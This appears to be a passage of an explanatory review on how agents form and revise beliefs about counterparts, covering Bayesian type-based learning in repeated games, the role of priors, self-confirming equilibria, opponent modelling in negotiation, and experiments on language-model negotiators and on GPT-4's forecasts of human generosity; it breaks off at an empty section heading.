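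HBA played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent. One was a randomly generated type, which it faced for 100 rounds. The other two, a fictitious player and a conditioned fictitious player, learned from HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds. A fictitious player assumes that the other side will keep choosing each move as often as it has so far, and a conditioned fictitious player keeps a separate count for each outcome of the previous round. For these two opponents, the researchers used only the 48 games in which the opponent had no single move that was always best.

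HBA's list always had ten types, the true one and nine generated at random. The researchers ran the experiment with each of three ways of generating types. Some types, including "trigger" agents that punished any deviation forever, aimed for a particular sequence of outcomes. Others were small decision trees or neural networks bred by simulated evolution.

They compared ten ways of setting the prior:

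- The **uniform** prior gave all types the same probability.
- The **random** prior gave a randomly chosen half of the types a probability of only 0.0001 each and divided the rest equally among the other half.
- Four **value** priors favoured types according to the payoffs that would result over the first five rounds if HBA played its best response. The "utility" prior used HBA's own payoff, the "Stackelberg" prior the opponent's, the "welfare" prior their sum and the "fairness" prior their product. Each value was raised to the tenth power, so a type worth 15 points received about nine times the probability of one worth 12.
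- Four **linear-programming** priors used the same measures but aimed to keep the loss from planning against the wrong type as small as possible.

HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet different priors led to significantly different long-run payoffs for every kind of type and opponent. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead HBA to make different opening moves. The opponent adapts to these moves, and HBA then has to respond to the changed opponent. By the time HBA's beliefs are correct, the two sides may have settled into a pattern that a different opening would have avoided.

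The priors also had consistent effects. The utility prior tended to raise HBA's own payoff, while the Stackelberg prior tended to raise the opponent's payoff, fairness and the players' combined payoff. Concentrating probability on fewer types does not by itself explain these effects, because the random prior was not consistently better or worse than the uniform one.

This can happen with the three types from the trading account. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an agent playing its best response earns 20 points against a player who always cooperates, 16 against tit-for-tat and 10 against a player who always defects. The utility prior therefore gives these types probabilities of about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.001. The opponents would earn 5, 13 and 10 points, so the Stackelberg prior gives a probability of 0.93 to tit-for-tat, 0.07 to the player who always defects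 and almost zero to the player who always cooperates.

Both priors put a high probability on the counterpart opening by cooperating (99.9% and 93%). But an agent with the utility prior opens by defecting, because it expects to be able to exploit the counterpart. An agent with the Stackelberg prior opens by cooperating if it plans at least two rounds ahead, because it expects retaliation if it defects. So two agents that both expect cooperation can behave in opposite ways, depending on why they expect it.

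### Two effects of planning further ahead

The number of rounds that HBA planned ahead could increase or decrease the effect of its prior. The prisoner's dilemma just described shows how deeper planning can increase it. An agent that considers only the current round defects under any prior, so the utility and Stackelberg priors produce the same opening. An agent that plans two rounds ahead also considers retaliation, so the two priors lead to different openings and perhaps to different results for the rest of the game.

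Planning even further ahead can reduce the effect, because the agent may see that repairing a bad start is worthwhile. Suppose a counterpart that has been betrayed will resume cooperation only after three cooperative moves in a row. The agent loses a point in each of those three rounds, so repairing the relationship appears worthwhile only if it plans at least six rounds ahead. Planning further ahead doesn't help against grim trigger once the agent has defected.

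Planning many rounds ahead also takes a lot of computation. Two players with two moves each can produce four outcomes in a round, so a six-round plan covers 4,096 possible sequences and a 20-round plan more than a trillion.

This study measured payoffs, combined welfare, fairness and whether play settled down. It provides good evidence that a prior can have lasting consequences even after the agent has corrected it. But it did not measure how accurately HBA forecast its opponents' moves or compare trusting priors with suspicious ones, so it cannot establish which kind of prior leads to better predictions. The true type was also always on the list, so the study does not show what happens when that type is missing.

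### When Bayesian learning leads to accurate forecasts

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually forecast each other's future play accurately if their initial beliefs give positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening under the strategies they actually use. This condition is met if each player gives the other's actual strategy a prior probability above zero, which economists call a grain of truth. If the players also know their own payoffs and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

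Even a small grain of truth limits how many bad predictions an agent can make. Suppose the counterpart's true type never acts at random and a suspicious agent gives it a prior of only 0.01. Each time the agent gives the counterpart's actual move a probability below one half, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability of the true type. Seven such surprises would raise it above 1, so there can be at most six. With a prior of 0.001 there can be at most nine. These few mistakes can still do serious harm, for example if one leads the agent to defect against grim trigger.

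The theorem concerns only the play that occurs, so it does not guarantee that the agent will learn the counterpart's type or how the counterpart would have answered a different move. An agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner satisfies the theorem from the first round, but it may always believe that its partner would never retaliate.

Albrecht and colleagues extended the result to HBA in games whose circumstances change from round to round, provided the counterpart keeps the same type throughout. Suppose it switches at random between two types, one that always chooses one move and one that always chooses another. Each type will sooner or later give an observed move a probability of zero. Because HBA multiplies these probabilities, both types end up at zero and HBA cannot make a forecast. Adding the probabilities avoids this, but it can leave HBA unsure of the correct type.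 In one of their examples, the counterpart always makes the same move, yet the correct type's probability settles at only two thirds, because a type that chooses at random gives that move a probability of one half.

### When the true type is missing

If none of the types an agent considers is right, Bayes' rule usually favours the one that fits best, and the agent can become almost certain of something false. Suppose a seller keeps its word in 60% of deals, but the buyer considers only an honest type that does so 90% of the time and a dishonest type that does so 20% of the time. If the seller keeps its word in 60 of the first 100 deals, the evidence favours the honest type by more than 1,000 to 1, and the buyer forecasts a 90% chance that the seller will keep its word in each future deal. If the seller had kept its word in 55 deals instead, the evidence would have favoured the dishonest type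 by an even larger factor, and the forecast would be 20%. Adding a 60% type would change both forecasts much more than starting with a moderately trusting or suspicious prior, which would make little difference.

The best-fitting type can also depend on what the agent does, because its actions affect the data. Economists call the possible end points of such learning Berk-Nash equilibria, a concept Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, as *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) explains, the agent's action must be optimal given its belief, and its belief must concentrate on the hypotheses that best explain the outcomes of that action. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the outcome probabilities under a hypothesis with the true ones.

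An agent can succeed even when every type it considers is wrong. Albrecht and colleagues describe a counterpart that alternates between left and right, starting with left, and an agent that must choose the same side once. If the agent considers two wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right, it still succeeds by the second round. But if it considers only a type that alternates starting with right, it chooses the wrong side every time while always expecting to succeed on the next attempt.

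They suggest two safeguards. The list can include a model that learns the counterpart's behaviour from scratch and gradually becomes more probable as the fixed types fail to predict that behaviour. The agent can also run a statistical test during play to check whether the observed moves are plausible for the type it believes in. In the example, the buyer would discover fairly quickly that 40 broken promises in 100 deals are far too many for a seller expected to break only ten.

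### Nachbar's objection

A longer list of types is more likely to include the true one, but no list can cover every counterpart. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a simple reason. For any method of forecasting whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a possible opponent who goes right whenever the method gives left the higher probability, and left otherwise. Against this opponent, the method never gives the actual move a probability above one half. This is true whether the prior is trusting, suspicious or neutral.

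Most counterparts are not designed to defeat a particular forecaster, so this alone would not be a serious objection to Kalai and Lehrer. Nachbar's main argument concerns two ordinary players who learn about each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives some probability to the other always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing the coin every time, and rules out everything else.

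If the second player shows heads in the first round, the first player can rule out "always tails". The best response is then heads, which wins against "always heads" and does as well as any other move against a random player. If the second player had shown tails, the best response would have been tails. The first player's best strategy therefore depends on what the other did, and none of the three types on the second player's list behaves like that. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each player's best strategy is one that the other had considered impossible.

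Suppose both open with heads. The first player then sticks to heads, hoping to match, while the second switches to tails, hoping to differ, so the first player loses every round after the first. It has now seen both a head and a tail, which rules out both constant types, so it must attribute any run of tails, however long, to chance. It keeps forecasting an even chance of heads and sees no reason to change its move.

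Adding more complicated types does not solve the problem, because the best response to a longer list is more complicated still. Nachbar (1997) generalised this to many repeated games, proving that each player chooses a strategy the other had ruled out. The result requires the lists to be "neutral", meaning roughly that they do not favour a strategy over trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with the two moves swapped.

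Lists that are not neutral can escape the objection. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until anyone else defects, and then to defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until just before the other is likely to stop. That is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's actual strategy is on the other's list. But the list contains no strategy that starts by defecting and later becomes cooperative, so the players can learn about each other only because they begin with similar and rather narrow ideas.

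Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy on the list. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, where players benefit from making compatible choices.

Wyeth and colleagues go further and construct a class that contains every strategy a computer can carry out, together with the best responses to beliefs about that class. They use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. This solves the theoretical problem, and a computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close the approximation is.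 The construction is not yet a practical method for an agent that has to judge a seller within a few rounds.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to agents that predict their own actions as well as other agents' behaviour. Two AI agents built from the same underlying model are likely to act alike, so each one's own choice is evidence about what the other will do. An agent inclined to cooperate can therefore reasonably expect more cooperation from the other, much as people who know nothing about a population can reasonably use their own choice as a first observation. The inference is only as reliable as the two agents are similar, and it would mislead an agent whose counterpart only appeared to be built the same way.

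### Correct forecasts that keep a false belief alive

Two agents can predict each other's moves perfectly and remain wrong about each other's type, even if both have the true type on their list of candidates. Suppose two tit-for-tat players begin with a record of mutual defection and 100 rounds left. Each assigns a probability of 0.995 to the other being an unconditional defector and 0.005 to the other playing tit-for-tat. Trying cooperation would raise a player's expected score only if the second probability were above 1/99, or about 0.01, so both keep defecting. Each correctly forecasts defection with certainty in every round, which gives a perfect Brier score of 0. Each earns 100 points, whereas mutual cooperation would have earned each of them 200.

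This is an example of a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. Beliefs about what would happen after other moves may be false. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's actual strategy. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), Pierpaolo Battigalli independently introduced the same idea in 1987 under the name "conjectural equilibrium".

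The two agents have no reason to change their minds, because nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. One cooperative move from either, even by accident, would prove to the other that it was not facing a player who always defects. Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this kind of error with a false belief that leads a government to adopt a new policy, whose results then reveal the mistake. Someone who avoids an action because of a false belief doesn't see the results that would correct it, so escaping from a bad self-confirming equilibrium requires enough experimentation with the avoided action.

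Trusting agents can hold self-confirming false beliefs too. Two tit-for-tat players who have always cooperated may each think the other would tolerate any betrayal. This mistake lowers their scores only if one of them acts on it, and then the other's retaliation corrects it. The suspicious pair's mistake loses each player a point in every round.

Experimentation may not lead an agent to the truth if all its hypotheses are wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypothesis's current probability, and acts as if it were true. In one case with two actions and two wrong hypotheses, a different action is best under each hypothesis, and each hypothesis fits the results of that action better than the other hypothesis does. The agent eventually settles on one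 of them, and chance partly determines which.

Better information can rule out some of these false beliefs without agents having to test them. In a model where players suspect that all their hypotheses may be wrong, Formenti shows that more informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes that self-confirming beliefs can support. If the suspicious agents could watch each other deal with a third party who cooperates, they would see that neither always defects.

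Knowing what the counterpart wants can also help. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that the basic concept of self-confirming equilibrium does not allow for players who use information about each other's payoffs to predict each other's behaviour. A buyer might never offer less than €150 because it believes the seller would scrap the bicycle rather than accept less. If the buyer knew that the seller would gain from any price above €120, it could dismiss that belief before making an offer.

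## Predicting a negotiating partner's priorities, limits and next offer

A buyer and a seller can both gain by telling each other what they want. But negotiators in competitive situations withhold this information for fear of exploitation, as Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues explain in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2015). So the buyer usually has to infer what the seller wants from the seller's offers.

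### Priorities, limits and acceptance

A negotiator may want to predict the counterpart's priorities, its reservation price, or its answer to a particular offer. Priorities are the weights the counterpart gives to different issues, such as price and delivery date, and they determine which exchanges would benefit both sides. The reservation price is the worst price the counterpart would accept, and it determines whether any sale is possible. Knowing both is not enough to predict whether the counterpart will accept an offer now. A seller with a reservation price of €120 would gain from selling at €140, but will probably refuse that offer if it plans to ask for €150 next. Many negotiating programs accept an offer only if it is better for them than the one they are about to make.

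According to Baarslag and colleagues, the oldest and most popular way to estimate a reservation price is Zeng and Sycara's Bayesian method. The buyer lists possible reservation prices, gives each a prior probability based on earlier negotiations, and updates these probabilities after every offer. Suppose the seller's reservation price is equally likely to be €100, €120 or €140, and the seller opens at €180. In past sales, 10% of sellers with a limit of €100 opened at that price, as did 40% of those with a limit of €120 and 30% of those with a limit of €140. The posterior probabilities are then 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, and the buyer's estimate rises from €120 to €125.

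*Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* found that bargaining positions largely determine how negotiators behave, yet negotiators mostly attribute each other's behaviour to personality traits such as cooperativeness. For example, a seller who refuses €140 because somebody else has offered €150 may look stubborn. A buyer who draws that conclusion will wrongly expect the seller to hold out even after the other offer has gone. The judgment can also be self-fulfilling, as it is when competitive people provoke others to compete.

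### The fixed-pie assumption

Many negotiators begin by assuming that the other side wants exactly the opposite of what they want. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie assumption because it treats negotiation as dividing a pie whose size nobody can change.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer and seller have agreed on a price but not on delivery or payment. Delivery tomorrow instead of in two weeks is worth €40 to the buyer and costs the seller €10. Payment in cash instead of by bank transfer is worth €30 to the seller and costs the buyer €10. Halfway outcomes have half these values. The table shows each side's gain compared with late delivery and a bank transfer:

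| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's actual gain | Seller's gain as a fixed-pie buyer predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in two weeks, bank transfer | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Delivery in one week, half in cash | €15 | €10 | −€15 |
| Delivery tomorrow, all in cash | €30 | €20 | −€30 |

Both sides do best if each concedes on the issue it cares less about. A buyer who makes the fixed-pie assumption expects the seller to lose €30 from that deal, so the buyer may never propose it.

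The zero-sum assumption is a suspicious prior about preferences, because it treats shared or tradable interests as unlikely. Like other zero-sum beliefs, it is separate from suspicion about honesty. It is correct when the two sides are negotiating over a single issue, such as price. A trusting prior about preferences can also be wrong. A buyer who assumes that the seller also wants early delivery may ask for delivery tomorrow without offering cash, and the seller will refuse because they would lose €10.

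In *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators in their two studies started out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They discovered possible joint gains mostly within the first few minutes of negotiating. Negotiators who perceived the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who learned about them early earned more than those who learned late.

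Thompson and Hastie distinguish two errors, which appeared to be unrelated. One is failing to see that the two sides weight the issues differently, as in the exchange of cash for early delivery. The other, the incompatibility error, is assuming a conflict over an issue on which both sides want the same thing. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes a simulation Thompson ran with eight issues, on two of which the parties had identical preferences. For at least one of those two, 39% of pairs still failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Negotiators who did agree on it often believed they had beaten the other side.

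A wrong starting assumption need not do much harm. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), Thompson and Hastie concluded that the important factor is whether negotiators discover the error early. If so, how readily negotiators revise a suspicious prior may matter more than whether they hold one. But people who learn quickly may also be better negotiators in other ways, so the link between early learning and earnings does not prove that early learning raises earnings.

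Having a side in the dispute seems to make people more likely to miss compatible interests. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely to notice them than the negotiators were. High involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain the negotiators' error.

Trust can help by leading the parties to exchange information, though some information is safer to reveal than the rest. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (2008), Hindriks and Tykhonov note that parties who trust each other enough may volunteer some information, but revealing a reservation price is generally unwise because the other side can then force that outcome. For example, a seller who admits to a minimum of €120 may be offered €121. If the seller says only that cash matters more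 than the delivery date, the buyer can use this to propose a better deal without learning the minimum. Even a suspicious negotiator can therefore often reveal its priorities safely.

### Inferring priorities from offers

If the seller reveals nothing, a program can estimate its priorities with Bayes' rule, much as type-based programs estimate a player's strategy. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that a deal's value to the seller is a weighted sum:

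value of a deal = Σ weight of issue × seller's rating of the outcome on that issue

The weights add up to 1, and ratings and values run from 0 to 1. Each hypothesis combines a ranking of the issues with a guess about which outcome the seller prefers on each issue. With two issues, the higher-ranked one gets a weight of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Unless the program has earlier information, it gives all hypotheses the same prior probability.

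An offer does not reveal how much it is worth to the seller, so the program has to assume something about how sellers make concessions. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the seller begins with its favourite deal and then gives up 0.05 of value per round, so an offer in round t should be worth about 1 − 0.05t. The likelihood of an offer under a hypothesis is proportional to

exp(−(assumed value − value under the hypothesis)² / 2σ²)

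where σ, the spread, expresses how far the seller may depart from the assumed schedule.

Suppose the bicycle's buyer considers two hypotheses, that the seller cares most about cash or most about late delivery. The seller first demands both cash and late delivery. In round four, it still wants cash but offers delivery in one week, which it rates at 0.5. This offer is worth 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83 to a seller who cares most about cash, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.67 to one who cares most about delivery. The buyer assumed a value of 0.8, which is closer to 0.83. The offer therefore raises the probability that cash matters most from 0.50 to 0.70 if the spread is 0.1, or to 0.97 if the spread is 0.05.

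This method worked well in Hindriks and Tykhonov's simulations. In a sale with four issues, both sides did better when the dealer used it to learn the buyer's priorities. The deal was worth 0.83 to the dealer and 0.76 to the buyer, compared with 0.64 and 0.56 when the dealer made concessions without considering those priorities.

### When the counterpart does not concede as assumed

The same calculation can make the buyer confident of something false. Suppose the seller cares most about late delivery but wants to finish quickly, and by round four has given up a third of the value instead of a fifth. This seller would make the offer of cash and delivery in one week, but the buyer with the narrow spread is still 97% sure that cash matters most. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that being too certain about the counterpart's tactics can lead to incorrect results.

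The program can also mistake a seller who never concedes for one who shares the buyer's interests. Suppose the seller demands cash and late delivery in every round, and the buyer is sure it wants cash but not whether it prefers early or late delivery. The program assumes that each offer is worth less to the seller than the previous one. If the offers don't change, the best-fitting hypotheses are those in which the repeated offer was never very good for the seller. With a spread of 0.1 and equal priors, the program calculates after the eighth identical offer that the seller is more than four times as likely to want early delivery as late delivery.

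The usual assumption that a counterpart will make concessions is therefore itself a trusting prior. Hindriks and Tykhonov's simulations did not test what happens when this assumption is badly wrong, because every program they compared faced the same opponent, which used a cooperative trade-off strategy. Hindriks and Tykhonov do suggest that if a counterpart bids almost at random, the probabilities of the agent's hypotheses will stay nearly equal, and the agent can hold firm until an acceptable offer arrives.

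Measuring how counterparts concede would be better than assuming a fixed schedule. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fit curves to the concessions of people and of four large language models. They measure the timing of concessions separately from each side's rigidity.

### Language models as opponent modellers

Language models can also infer priorities without an explicit list of hypotheses. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (2025). Four negotiating programs played each other in five settings, including a car sale and a holiday plan, with at most 20 rounds per negotiation. Eight language models then read one side's offers and estimated how much weight that side gave each issue and how much it valued each outcome. The 60 negotiations provided 120 tasks, one for each side.

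The researchers used the estimates to rank all possible deals in each setting, between 240 and 625 of them, and compared this ranking with the program's true one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. They also measured the typical error in a deal's estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they ran two simple statistical rules. The "frequentist" rule gives an issue more weight each time the program leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next, and counts early offers more heavily. These are averages over the five settings for this rule and four of the language models:

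| | Correlation with true ranking | Typical error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist rule | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| O4 Mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

In Kuru and colleagues' results, the frequentist rule ranked deals better on average than any of the eight language models, mainly because it did so well in the setting where the two sides' interests conflicted most, with a correlation of 0.90. The best language models were better at estimating how much a deal was worth. The paper's conclusion that language models generally outperform the traditional rules in most settings therefore goes further than its figures support. An agent choosing between two offers mainly needs the ranking, whereas one deciding how much to ask for in return also needs the values.

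The experiment's design also favoured the concession assumption. The language models were told in their instructions that early offers reflect true ideals and later ones show concessions, and all four programs that produced the offers used human-like concession strategies. The experiment therefore did not test whether the models could detect a counterpart that broke the pattern. Newer models have since overtaken those tested.

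### A prior measured on other agents

A negotiator can also start from records of how other counterparts behaved instead of assuming conflict or concession. Hindriks and Tykhonov proposed starting their program from an average of many negotiators' preferences. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested a similar idea for predicting decisions.

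Their data came from two games in which AI agents exchange offers and written messages. In the first, the agents divide a sum of money that in most versions is worth less to them the longer they take. In the second, they haggle over the price of an item and may not know what it is worth to the other side. The researchers learned how agents typically behave from a tournament of more than 60,000 games between 13 language models from six companies, all given identical instructions.

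The 91 agents to predict came from a student competition in December 2025. This count includes each version that the 34 teams entered at different stages. The agents all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, but differed in their instructions, control code and fixed rules. Agents in the first population differed instead in their underlying model.

For each student agent, the predictor received 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 complete earlier games. It then had to forecast whether the agent would accept an offer in a new game, or what it would offer next. The forecasting method has four steps:

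1. Turn each decision into a row of a table, with the rules of the game, the round, the offers so far and a numerical summary of the conversation.
2. Have a small language model read the same situation, discard its answer, and add its internal activations to the row. These are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
3. Combine up to 3,000 decisions from the 13 tournament models with the student agent's own earlier decisions, marking which rows belong to the same agent.
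4. Give all these rows, with their known outcomes, to a model designed for predicting from tables, which forecasts the new decision.

The researchers compared this with direct prompting, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash read the current game and the agent's earlier games and made the forecast itself. The table shows how well each method separated acceptances from refusals after 16 earlier games, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 for guessing):

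| | Direct prompting | Table without the small model's activations | Best full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Haggling over a price | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The difference was much larger when the methods had no earlier games by the agent. In the price game, direct prompting scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while a version of the full method that used Google's small Gemma model scored 0.74 from the behaviour of other agents alone. In the division game, the same version scored 0.67 with no earlier games and 0.83 with 16.

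Direct prompting was even worse at forecasting the next offer. In the division game, even after 16 games, its errors for the typical agent were larger than if it had always guessed that agent's average offer. The table-based method had a typical error of $552 when the agents were dividing $10,000, and adding the activations reduced it to $473. In the price game, adding the activations did not clearly improve offer forecasts, because the offer history already predicted the next offer well.

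Direct prompting did not include the 3,000 decisions by other agents, so the comparison does not show that language models are inherently poor forecasters. A fairer test would give both methods the same records. For choosing a prior, the main result is that having those records makes it possible to predict an unfamiliar agent much better than chance before seeing any of its games.

Records of past behaviour supply the strength of a prior as well as its level, so they also show how quickly to change a forecast, which a decision to be trusting or suspicious does not. Suppose records show that sellers accept a certain kind of offer 60% of the time. In one market, every seller accepts it with a probability of 0.6, while in another, 60% of sellers always accept it and the rest never do. The first forecast should be 0.6 in both markets. After a seller refuses once, the forecast for that seller's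 next answer should stay at 0.6 in the first market and fall to zero in the second.

Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that their two games differ in this way. When they removed the marker showing which decisions came from the same agent, the Gemma version's score after 16 games fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in the division game, but only from 0.83 to 0.82 in the price game. Removing information about the rules and offers reduced the price-game score to 0.62. Whether an agent accepted a price therefore depended much more on its situation than on which agent it was.

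The area under the curve measures how well the forecasts separate accepted offers from rejected ones, but not whether the probabilities are accurate, so they could all be too high if the student agents accepted far fewer offers than the tournament models. The forecasts of next offers were also far off for some agents, so the researchers reported medians. The method also needs records of a relevant population. A prior built from records of honest traders would make an agent dangerously trusting in a market full of cheats.

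### Why accurate models may not improve deals

A good prediction improves a negotiator's result only if the negotiator acts on it well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some negotiations, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, along with advice to demand something in return for every concession. There were 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 means a deal is no better for that side than walking away, and 1 is its ideal deal:

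| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.07 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.04 is less certain, but nothing suggests that the seller benefited. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained 0.07 and the seller lost slightly.

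The informed agents had noticed the information. Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of the statements informed buyers made about the seller's preferences in their written reasoning were correct. Informed sellers were also much more accurate than uninformed agents. This mostly shows that the informed agents took note of a list they had received. But uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they had inferred something from the conversation.

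Sellers went wrong in how they used their beliefs about the buyer. They tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and got little or nothing in return on the terms they cared about most. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

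The instructions may partly explain this. They told both agents that making a deal is important and that any deal above the reservation value is better than none, and the researchers set that value at the worst possible contract. Agents with a good alternative to the deal, or less encouragement to agree, might have bargained harder. The instructions would not explain why sellers conceded more than buyers, since both received the same ones.

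Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they would ask for in return. The plans did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the buyer accepted $5,000 for it. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but they moved the old car's price in opposite directions.

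Among pairs that reached a deal, those who knew each other's priorities came closer to the best available agreement. In the experiment with written plans, uninformed pairs without plans had a combined score of 1.10 when they reached a deal, and failed to reach one 5% of the time. For informed pairs without plans, the figures were 1.17 and 13%. If a failure counts as zero for both sides, the averages become 1.05 and 1.01, and the advantage of being informed disappears. The failure rates vary too much between experiments to establish that information did harm, since uninformed pairs failed 13% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

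Hindriks and Tykhonov's program had a rule that these agents lacked. At each turn, it considered the offers that were as good for itself as its last one and used its prediction of the other side's priorities to choose the one they would like best. It accepted a lower value for itself only when it could no longer improve the offer for the other side in this way. In the bicycle sale, a seller following this rule would offer delivery tomorrow only in return for something, such as cash, that made up for the €10 cost.

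*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes ways to improve language models' bargaining directly, through prompting and further training based on how much an agent gains from its deals and on human preferences. *TERMS-Bench* tests 13 language-model negotiators on the same 1,800 simulated negotiations and scores how well they model the counterpart separately from the share of the available gains they win. The separate scores can show whether an agent that gets poor deals misjudged its counterpart or judged it correctly but bargained badly.

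## What language models expect of their counterparts

In the car-sale experiment, language models had information about what the other side wanted and often made concessions without getting much in return. A model's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to its expectations. It may cooperate because it predicts cooperation in return, or because training made it generous regardless of what the other side does. To learn what a model expects, an experimenter has to ask it for a forecast or look for one in its internal activations.

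### Forecasts of human generosity

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, overestimated how generous people are. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave it the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments. In this game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The divider doesn't need to predict anyone's response, so the division depends only on how much the divider cares about the other person. For each experiment, GPT-4 estimated how 1,000 people in the experiment's country would divide the money.

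In the 94 experiments with the standard game, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, while GPT-4 forecast 42.4%. Its forecast was too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments, the researchers could also compare how many people made each of the most common choices:

| | GPT-4's forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Gave half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

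GPT-4 did somewhat better at predicting which circumstances make people generous. Six experiments offered the same choice between giving everything and giving nothing, but described it with different verbs. As GPT-4 had predicted, people were most generous when the instructions used the word "steal", but 29% were generous, compared with a forecast of 55%. With the word "boost", 5% were generous, compared with a forecast of 37%. GPT-4 therefore distinguished between the situations to some extent, but its forecasts were poorly calibrated. Subtracting 12 percentage points from every forecast would correct the average for the standard game but leave most of the error in these versions.

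Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability*, found that GPT-4o also overestimated altruism, and called this an "optimistic bias". In their earlier paper, they suggested the bias could come from the model's training text or from later training on people's ratings of its answers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may not share the bias.

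GPT-4's generosity also made it seem more trusting than it was. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it $10 in a trust game and in a dictator game. Any money it sent tripled in both games, but only in the trust game could the receiver send some back. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, while people in an earlier study had sent $6.00 and $3.60. The possibility of repayment added $2.40 to what people sent but only $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent. Treating the $6.90 as a measure of GPT-4's confidence in the receiver would therefore greatly overestimate that confidence, much as Fetchenhauer and Dunning's players seemed more optimistic than they were.

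### How often models cooperate

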